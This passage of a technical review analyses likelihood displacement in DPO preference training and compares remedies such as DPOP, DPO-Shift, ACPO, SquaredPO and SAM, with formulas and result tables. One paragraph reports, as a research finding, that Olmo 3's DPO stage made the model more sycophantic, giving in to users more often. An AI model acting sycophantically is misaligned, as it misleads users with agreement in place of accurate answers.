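DPO also limits the distance from the reference model only through the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries for one epoch. The log-probability of the model's own summaries was then on average 69 higher than under the reference model. A penalty on this difference, computed from fresh samples, reduced it to 49 and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. After five epochs, the penalty again kept the model closer to the reference than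 plain DPO did. These results support the practical side of the coverage argument, although the penalty also restrains training in general.

### Raising chosen responses and lowering rejected ones

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately measured how the two parts of the DPO gradient affect answers to new prompts. One part makes chosen responses more likely, and the other makes rejected responses less likely. They had the fully trained model answer held-out prompts and called its answers endpoints. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the inner product between the gradient of each part of the loss and the gradient that would make the endpoints more likely. A positive value means that part was moving the model towards the endpoints.

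They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and used two sets of prompts:

| Held-out prompts | Raising chosen responses | Lowering rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | main push towards the endpoints | no clear push towards them |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness, early in training | towards the endpoints | away from them |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness, late in training | away from the endpoints | towards them |

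Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. The final answers on unfamiliar prompts therefore depend heavily on the late stage of training, when the model is moving away from rejected responses. The rejected-response part of the gradient pushes the model away from those responses without providing a replacement, so what the model writes instead depends on which alternatives the network's shared features connect to them.

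Endpoints are whatever the model ends up writing, so a push towards them can be good or bad. Wang and colleagues therefore tried removing each part while it was pushing away from the endpoints. One run removed the lowering part early in training, and another removed the raising part late in training. Both changes reduced the win rate, so each part seems to restrain the other usefully. Yet their improved version of DPO gradually shifts weight from the raising part to the lowering part, so it partly makes both of these harmful changes. It still beat plain DPO, perhaps because the shift is gradual and the total weight stays constant. The best balance between the parts remains unclear.

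The unfamiliar prompts were also fairly close to the training data, since both datasets contain requests for help. In PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own samples, the lowering part never steadily pushed towards the endpoints, so the late reversal may be specific to training on fixed pairs.

### Which pairs extend well

In all these experiments, training amplified whatever differed consistently between chosen and rejected responses. Differences that vary at random from pair to pair mostly cancel in the average gradient, while even a small difference adds up if it is in the same direction in every pair. For the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs that improved Tülu, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels based on model size, so quality differed consistently. In the AToKE pairs, the facts differed in only 15% of pairs, but the style differed throughout. The pairs in which both responses were refusals,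 which made models refuse less often, also differed mainly in wording.

The content of the rejected response matters as much as its contrast with the chosen one. Lowering the rejected response's probability helps if it contains errors the model should avoid, and hurts if it contains correct facts, a refusal the model should keep, or work better than the model's own. The Tülu results show that a chosen response of modest quality is less of a problem, provided training stops before the accidental differences between the two responses outweigh the useful one. None of the experiments varied these properties independently, so their relative importance is unknown.

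The same preference pairs can generalize well for one behaviour and badly for another. Olmo 3's DPO stage improved its benchmark results but also made the model more sycophantic. Measuring both teachers' sycophancy beforehand would have shown the risk, since Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, but reading individual pairs would not have revealed it.

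## What changes to the loss or the data reveal about the cause

Most proposed remedies for likelihood displacement target one suspected cause, so a remedy that works is some evidence for that cause. But "works" can mean either that chosen responses stop losing probability or that the model writes better responses, and experiments have often found one without the other.

### The range of weights that avoids both failures

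In the theory of gradient entanglement, losses differ only in the weights d⁺ and d⁻ that they give to the chosen and rejected gradients, g⁺ and g⁻. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen and colleagues look for weights that make the rejected response less likely without lowering the chosen one. They call this range the disentanglement band, and it follows from their formulas for the two rates of change. Let s be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is typically positive, and k the length of g⁻ divided by the length of g⁺. The condition is then

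s · k ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ k / s

If the ratio is below the lower limit, the chosen response loses probability, and if it is above the upper limit, the rejected response gains probability. With k = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the band runs from 0.75 to 3, so DPO, whose ratio is 1, is inside it. With s = 0.9, the band runs from 1.35 to 1.67, and DPO is below it. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, so a fixed ratio is more likely to fall outside it.

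Some losses adjust the ratio as training proceeds. DIL-BCE, for example, uses the weights d⁺ = σ(−Δ⁺) and d⁻ = σ(Δ⁻), where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities relative to the reference model. Both weights start at one half. If the chosen log-probability has fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 6, the weights are 0.95 and 0.0025, so the push on the chosen response is almost 400 times as strong. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, both DPO and DIL-BCE widened the margin, but DIL-BCE avoided the fall in both log-probabilities that occurred with DPO.

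Chen and colleagues' own remedy, reward calibration, works with any of these losses. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged and rescales the two parts of the gradient to bring the ratio into the band. It often produced the intended pattern across losses and model sizes, and improved benchmark results in several settings. Because it changes only the weights on the two parts of the gradient, it is the most direct test of whether entanglement is a cause. Chen and colleagues add that preserving the chosen response's probability isn't always the best goal.

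### Anchoring the chosen response

*Smaug*, the paper that blamed small edit distances for displacement, proposed a loss called DPOP:

L_DPOP = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ max(0, −Δ⁺)))

DPOP's extra term is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once it becomes less likely, the ratio d⁺/d⁻ jumps from 1 to 1 + λ. Suppose β = 0.1, λ = 5, and the log-probabilities have fallen by 3 for the chosen response and 10 for the rejected one. The DPO loss is 0.40, but the DPOP loss is 1.17, higher than at the start of training. A simpler alternative adds a constant times −log π(y⁺ | x) to the loss, which pushes up the chosen response's probability throughout training.

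A likelihood term had already raised accuracy on GSM8K and prevented the loss of refusals in the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. On general chat data, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, found the opposite. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on UltraFeedback and used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

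| Training after SFT | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Imitating the chosen responses | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The last row shows that imitating UltraFeedback's chosen responses made the model much worse, so a term that ties the model to those responses probably holds it back. In contrast, the chosen solutions on GSM8K were correct, and the chosen responses in the safety experiment were often refusals that the model should keep. The value of an anchor therefore depends on the quality of the chosen responses.

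The comparison has only one result for each of the two losses, so a weaker anchor might have done better. It also doesn't include log-probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the anchors kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

### Less weight on the rejected response

Another approach weakens the push against the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* multiplies its reward by a factor f, usually between 0 and 1:

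L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − fΔ⁻))

The ratio d⁺/d⁻ becomes 1/f. Compared with a DPO step from the same model, one step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · (g⁺ · g⁻), and the margin by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²).

The researchers measured the signs of both expressions for an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so a lower f usually helps the chosen response at the expense of the margin. Their averages imply that the first step gives up about four units of margin for each unit the chosen response gains. The second expression has the same sign as the rejected response's change under DPO, so for each of the other 18.3% of pairs, a DPO step on that pair alone would make the rejected response more likely.

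Over a whole run, small changes in f had large effects. With f = 0.95, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.22 instead of 0.05. Even with f = 0.99, the chosen log-probabilities were visibly higher, while ranking accuracy hardly changed. With f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

The under-specification of the DPO loss explains this sensitivity. DPO corresponds to f = 1, where the loss stays the same if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. The same fall raises the loss when f is below 1 and lowers it when f is above 1. With f above 1, the model can therefore bring the loss close to zero by making both responses ever less likely, without learning to distinguish them.

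Protecting the chosen responses didn't reliably improve the model's answers. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that a judge model marks out of 10:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO (f = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

DPO-Shift with f = 0.5 gave the chosen responses the most probability but scored lower than every method except SFT, and f = 0.95 was no better than DPO. With f close to 1, DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and had to consider how close each response was to it, which favours a method that stays near the chosen responses.

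Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, let the weight vary during training. They work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In their explanation, the correct names of objects often appear in both responses, so pushing the rejected response down also makes those names less likely. The model then relies on what usually follows in text instead of what the image shows. With r⁺ = βΔ⁺ and r⁻ = βΔ⁻, the loss is

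L_ACPO = −log σ(r⁺ − α r⁻), with α = (r⁺ − 0.1n) / r⁻

Here n is the total number of tokens in both responses, so the target margin, 0.1n, grows with length. For 200 tokens the target is 20, so rewards of 10 and −20 give α = 0.5. The implementation keeps α between 0.3 and 0.95 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 320,000 private preference pairs. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. Under ACPO, they ended near +10 and −20. Over a full run, ACPO therefore kept the chosen responses more probable than DPO did without reducing the margin, which was about 30 under ACPO and 27 under DPO. With β = 0.1, DPO's final reward of +2 still puts the chosen log-probability 20 above the reference, so DPO lost part of an earlier gain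 but did not cause displacement in the strict sense.

The chosen reward is at best a rough guide to scores on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. The 14B model scored 88.5 before preference training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. DPO-Shift reached 89.0, although it raised the chosen reward only about half as much as ACPO. With the 8B model, DPO and DPO-Shift both scored 86.9, while ACPO scored 89.3.

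It's also unclear how much the varying weight α contributes. If the rejected reward is negative, α drops below 0.95 only after r⁺ − 0.95r⁻ has passed the target. The expression inside σ is then at least as large as the target. With a target of 20, the pair's gradient weight is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training on that pair has practically ended by the time α falls. For long responses, ACPO is thus often close to DPO-Shift with f = 0.95.

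One exception is that the implementation computes α per batch, so a lower value can still affect pairs that lag behind the rest. Another is that the formula sets α to its minimum of 0.3 when the rejected reward is positive and the chosen reward is below the target. Huang and colleagues mainly analyze negative rejected rewards, but the positive case could explain part of the difference from DPO-Shift.

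### Where the penalty is smallest

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* looks for the cause in the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. KL belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f = Σ π_ref(y) · f(t_y), with t_y = π(y) / π_ref(y) and f(1) = 0

For KL, f(t) = t ln t. Suppose a model maximizes expected reward minus β · D_f and gives every response some probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − βf′(t_y) must be the same for all responses. The reward difference in a pair is therefore β[f′(t⁺) − f′(t⁻)]. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives

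L = −log σ(βf′(t⁺) − βf′(t⁻))

For KL, f′(t) = ln t + 1, which gives the DPO loss. The derivation fails if the optimum gives some response zero probability. The paper proves that, when f′ has a limit at zero, the optimum gives every response nonzero probability if and only if that limit is minus infinity. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but this is unnecessary.

The derivation compares only the two responses in a pair, so it never uses the penalty on any other response. A second optimization problem that penalizes only the responses in the training data therefore leads to the same loss. In that problem, a model can move probability to responses outside the data without penalty.

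Assume that f has a single lowest point, at c ≤ 1, and that some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as every response in it. Then every optimal model for the second problem gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability. If a model gave one of them more, moving the excess to the best outside response would reduce the penalty on the response in the data without adding a penalty on the outside response or lowering the expected reward, so the model couldn't be optimal.

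The function t ln t is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37. This is harmless across a full distribution, because the ratios must average 1 under the reference model and KL is then smallest when every ratio is 1. When only two responses are penalized, nothing keeps their ratios near 1. The assumption about rewards is mild, since the data usually contain only two of a prompt's possible responses.

Take the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. Let β = 1, let the chosen response be as good as the best outside response, and let the rejected one have a reward lower by 1. Penalizing only the pair gives these optimal probabilities:

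| | Reference | KL, lowest at t = 0.37 | Penalty with its lowest point at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Rejected response | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| All other responses | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The last column uses f(t) = ½(ln t)², the penalty behind the paper's new loss:

L_SquaredPO = −log σ(β[(ln t⁺)/t⁺ − (ln t⁻)/t⁻])

The theorem describes optimal solutions and does not show that training reaches them. DPO's loss also follows from the original problem with its full penalty, so the theorem identifies an additional solution that minimizes the loss. Placing the penalty's lowest point at 1 or above is also only a necessary condition for avoiding displacement. Even with SquaredPO's penalty, the theorem implies that no response in the data rises above its reference probability.

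The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four epochs with β = 0.01. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to the starting model's. It includes χPO, whose penalty is lowest at t = 0.57.

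| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After four epochs, the three methods ranked in the order of their lowest points, as the theory suggests. After one epoch they differed little, and SquaredPO and DPO were also about equal on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

But SquaredPO may avoid damage by changing the model less. It replaces ln t with (ln t)/t, where t is a response's probability divided by its probability at the start of training. At t = 1/100, ln t is −4.6 and (ln t)/t is −460. With β = 0.01, the SquaredPO loss therefore drops to 0.01 once the rejected response is a hundredth as likely as at the start, even if the chosen response's probability hasn't changed. DPO with the same β needs a log-probability margin of 460 to reach that loss. Win rates that stay at about 51% are also consistent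 with a model that has barely changed. DPO with β = 1 would be an informative control because it would need a margin of only 4.6.

The entanglement formulas also support smaller changes as the explanation. SquaredPO's weight on a response grows as the response becomes less likely. If the chosen response is at a tenth of its reference probability and the rejected one is at a hundredth of its own, d⁺/d⁻ is only 0.06. For similar responses, this ratio would favour a joint fall in probability more than DPO's ratio of 1 does.

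### Counteracting the squeezing effect

Luo and colleagues, who describe the squeezing effect as growth along directions of high curvature, tried to slow that growth through the optimizer. They use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, and computes the gradient there. In their one-token model, a step then multiplies each component of the residual by

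1 − η‖h‖²(λ + ρ̃λ²)

where ρ̃ is a rescaled version of ρ. For a rejected token η is negative, and giving ρ̃ the same sign slows the growth, most strongly where the curvature λ is high. In the earlier four-token example, ρ̃ = −1 lowers the largest growth factor from 1.33 to 1.22 and hardly changes the other two. For language models, Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which adds 2 to 3% to the training time.

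For both GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, SAM raised the log-probabilities of chosen responses, slowed the fall in those of rejected responses, and kept the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. The last effect would be expected if SAM specifically counteracts squeezing.

Answers usually improved too. On HH-RLHF, a judge preferred Pythia's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 60.5% of the time, up from 56.4% with ordinary DPO. On TL;DR, the rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. However, the benefit depended on ρ, and only one of the four strengths tested beat DPO on all four Pythia measures.

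SAM is a general method for reducing overfitting, so it may have improved the answers that way rather than by reducing squeezing. With Mistral-7B, it lowered the loss on held-out pairs and raised ranking accuracy at almost the same training loss. Better generalization could improve the generated text even if displacement did no harm.

Luo and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On test prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. Filtering half the pairs by CHES score gave 78.5%, and combining the filter with SAM gave 87.7%. These percentages fit a test set of 65 prompts, so DPO with and without SAM would differ by three refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate much less than in the original experiment, which left less of a drop for SAM to reverse.

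### Treating ambiguous pairs differently

Some researchers blame pairs in which neither response is clearly better. Sun and colleagues' γ-PO method raises the target margin for pairs with a wide reward margin and lowers it for pairs with a narrow one. Suppose two pairs have reward margins of 0.2 and 2, and both targets start at 0.5. Changing the targets to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the first pair's gradient weight from 0.57 to 0.50 and raises the second's from 0.18 to 0.23. This partly offsets the loss's usual tendency to give hard pairs more weight.

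A target scales the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one equally, so it can't change whether a step on that pair alone lowers the chosen response's probability. It can affect displacement only by changing the balance between pairs. Sun and colleagues' main results measure the models' answers rather than log-probabilities. Adding the varying targets to DPO raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another set of difficult prompts, for all four models they tried. The gains ranged from 1.1 points for Mistral-7B to 6.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

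They also reversed some of the labels in Mistral's training data. The table shows average win rates for SimPO alone, with varying targets, and with label smoothing, which mixes a little of the reversed label into every pair's loss:

| Reversed labels | SimPO | Varying targets | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.9% | 29.0% | 27.1% |
| 10% | 24.9% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 24.1% |

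Varying targets probably help for some reason other than discounting wrong labels. If discounting were the reason, their advantage over SimPO should grow with the number of wrong labels, but it was 2.1 points without added errors, 1.4 with 10% and 1.6 with 20%. The advantage of label smoothing did grow, from 0.2 to 1.0, although all these differences are small.

Sun and colleagues interpret their method as label smoothing that is stronger for ambiguous pairs. Their approximation doesn't support this, because lowering the target corresponds to negative smoothing when the chosen response already has the higher reward.

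Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, trains on ambiguous pairs without applying the DPO loss to them. It treats a pair as harder when language models gave its two responses closer ratings. It applies DPO to the easier pairs, starting with the widest rating gaps, and then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 hardest pairs. LLaMA-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO, and its raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, however, its win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

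The results depended on which pairs were used for imitation. Using imitation for half of the data reduced the length-corrected rate to 3.8%, about the level of the SFT model. In another run, Pang and colleagues used imitation for the second-hardest tenth of the pairs and still used DPO for the hardest tenth. The length-corrected rate was 8.7%, so a final round of imitation doesn't by itself explain the gain on that measure. The raw rate stayed high at 30.3%.

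It is doubtful that MixDPO works by preventing displacement. Its rationale is that difficult pairs, those with a small rating gap, contain nearly identical responses, so training on them lowers the probability of both. But two answers can be equally good without being alike, and in UltraFeedback these pairs tended to have embeddings that were further apart. Selecting pairs by embedding distance instead gave a length-corrected rate of 8.8%, though that run also used a lower learning rate. Unreliable labels would explain the results at least as well, and we can't tell which explanation is right without log-probabilities for the chosen responses.

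The table compares each remedy with plain DPO in the same experiment:

| Remedy | Suspected cause | Chosen responses' probability | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term, GSM8K | Loss doesn't fix the chosen probability | Rose instead of falling | Much more accurate |
| Likelihood term, UltraFeedback | Same | Not reported | Worse |
| DPOP, UltraFeedback | Same | Not reported | Worse |
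| Reward calibration | Unbalanced gradient weights | Often stopped falling | Better in several settings |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | Push against similar rejected responses | Much higher | No better on MT-Bench |
| ACPO | Push against shared tokens | Higher, with a similar margin | Fewer false objects on POPE |
| SquaredPO | KL penalty lowest below the reference probability | Fell much less | Equal after one epoch, better after four |
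| SAM on the output layer | Squeezing effect | Higher | Better at a well-chosen strength |
| γ-PO | Ambiguous or mislabelled pairs | Not reported | Better |
| MixDPO | Preference loss on ambiguous pairs | Not reported | Better on AlpacaEval 2, worse on Arena-Hard with LLaMA |
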